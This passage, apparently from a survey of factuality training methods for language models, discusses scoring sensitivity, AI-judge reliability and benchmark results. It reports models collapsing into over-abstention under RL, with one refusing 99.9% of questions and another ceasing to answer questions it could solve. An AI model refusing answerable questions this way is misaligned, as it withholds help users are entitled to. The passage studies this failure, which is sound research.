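where *a* is the probability of answering, *m* the average advantage of answering over abstaining, and *v*₀ the starting log-odds. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both the reward's push and the penalty's pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull back toward answering fades just when the model needs it.

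If each question had its own *v*, the model would still learn roughly when to answer. But when questions share parameters, penalties on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. Che and colleagues saw this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. Their proof does not cover an ordinary Transformer. Their remedy is to have the model always answer and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold for abstaining only after training.

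*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found a similar collapse in models that use search tools. Without prior SFT, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led them to refuse 99.9% of questions.

### How much the scores depend on the measurement

Amatya and colleagues also varied the way they scored the same answers:

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
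| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision fell by about 20 points |
| Raise the target number of claims from 5 to 29 | The starting model's biography F1 fell from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Use a different AI judge | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels changed |

The first two rows leave out FAITH because its answers were too short to compare. Except for the large losses, these changes affected the scores more than the choice of method did.

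A change in the test affects a comparison only if it shifts some scores more than others. The large TruthfulQA losses appeared with both judges, but the ranking on biographies depended on the evidence source. FactGRPO's precision was slightly below the starting model's when claims were checked with web search, but significantly above it when they were checked with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, so it is probably the worse test of whether a claim is true, although other papers use it.

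To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers each judged 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates applied to the starting model's biographies, its real precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed several models and kinds of prompt. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so it overstates how much irrelevant material the answers contain.

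An AI judge without the right evidence may rely on what it learned in training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong when it saw only the question and answer, and 15% when it also saw the relevant source. A judge given an unrelated source flagged more text in error-free answers than one given no source.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) found a separate problem with TruthfulQA, where cue words can help a model pick the true answer without knowing which answer is true. The paper released a cleaned set of 476 answer pairs. The problem casts more doubt on multiple-choice scores, such as those reported for F-DPO, than on tests where the model writes its own answer.

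### Other tests by outside groups

Two groups tested reinforcement learning on VeriScore precision, the main part of FactGRPO's reward, as a baseline for their own methods. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that it reduced false claims by Qwen3-8B, and *Only Say What You Know* reports that it raised Llama-3.1-8B's VeriScore. Neither group had much reason to exaggerate the gains from a competing method. Their results make it more likely that the short training run, or some other difference in the setup, caused much of FactGRPO's failure in the common test.

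Ren and colleagues tested the TruthRL reward and two versions of DPO alongside KnowRL. One version trained the model to prefer answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The other followed Tian and colleagues and trained the model to prefer its own most factual answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, first with the model always choosing its most probable next token, then averaged over five answers sampled with some randomness.

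| Training | DeepSeek 7B, most probable | DeepSeek 7B, sampled | Skywork 7B, most probable | Skywork 7B, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 62.5% | 76.3% | 59.5% |
| DPO, DeepSeek-R1's answers | 88.0% | 76.3% | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| DPO, model's own answers | 59.7% | 61.7% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| TruthRL | 61.0% | 50.7% | 56.0% | 49.1% |
| KnowRL | 57.7% | 48.3% | 60.3% | 40.2% |

DPO on another model's answers made both Skywork and the DeepSeek model give wrong answers more often, while DPO on their own answers usually helped. For Skywork, DPO on its own answers did about as well as the online methods. For the DeepSeek model, the gain almost disappeared when the researchers sampled answers. The online methods reduced wrong answers in every test, but without sampling, neither they nor DPO on a model's own answers increased the number of correct answers.

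How the model chose tokens mattered almost as much as training. Sampling alone cut the untrained DeepSeek model's wrong answers by 15.5 points, while KnowRL without sampling cut them by 20.3 points. If two papers use different methods to generate answers, that difference could create or hide a gain as large as the ones they report.
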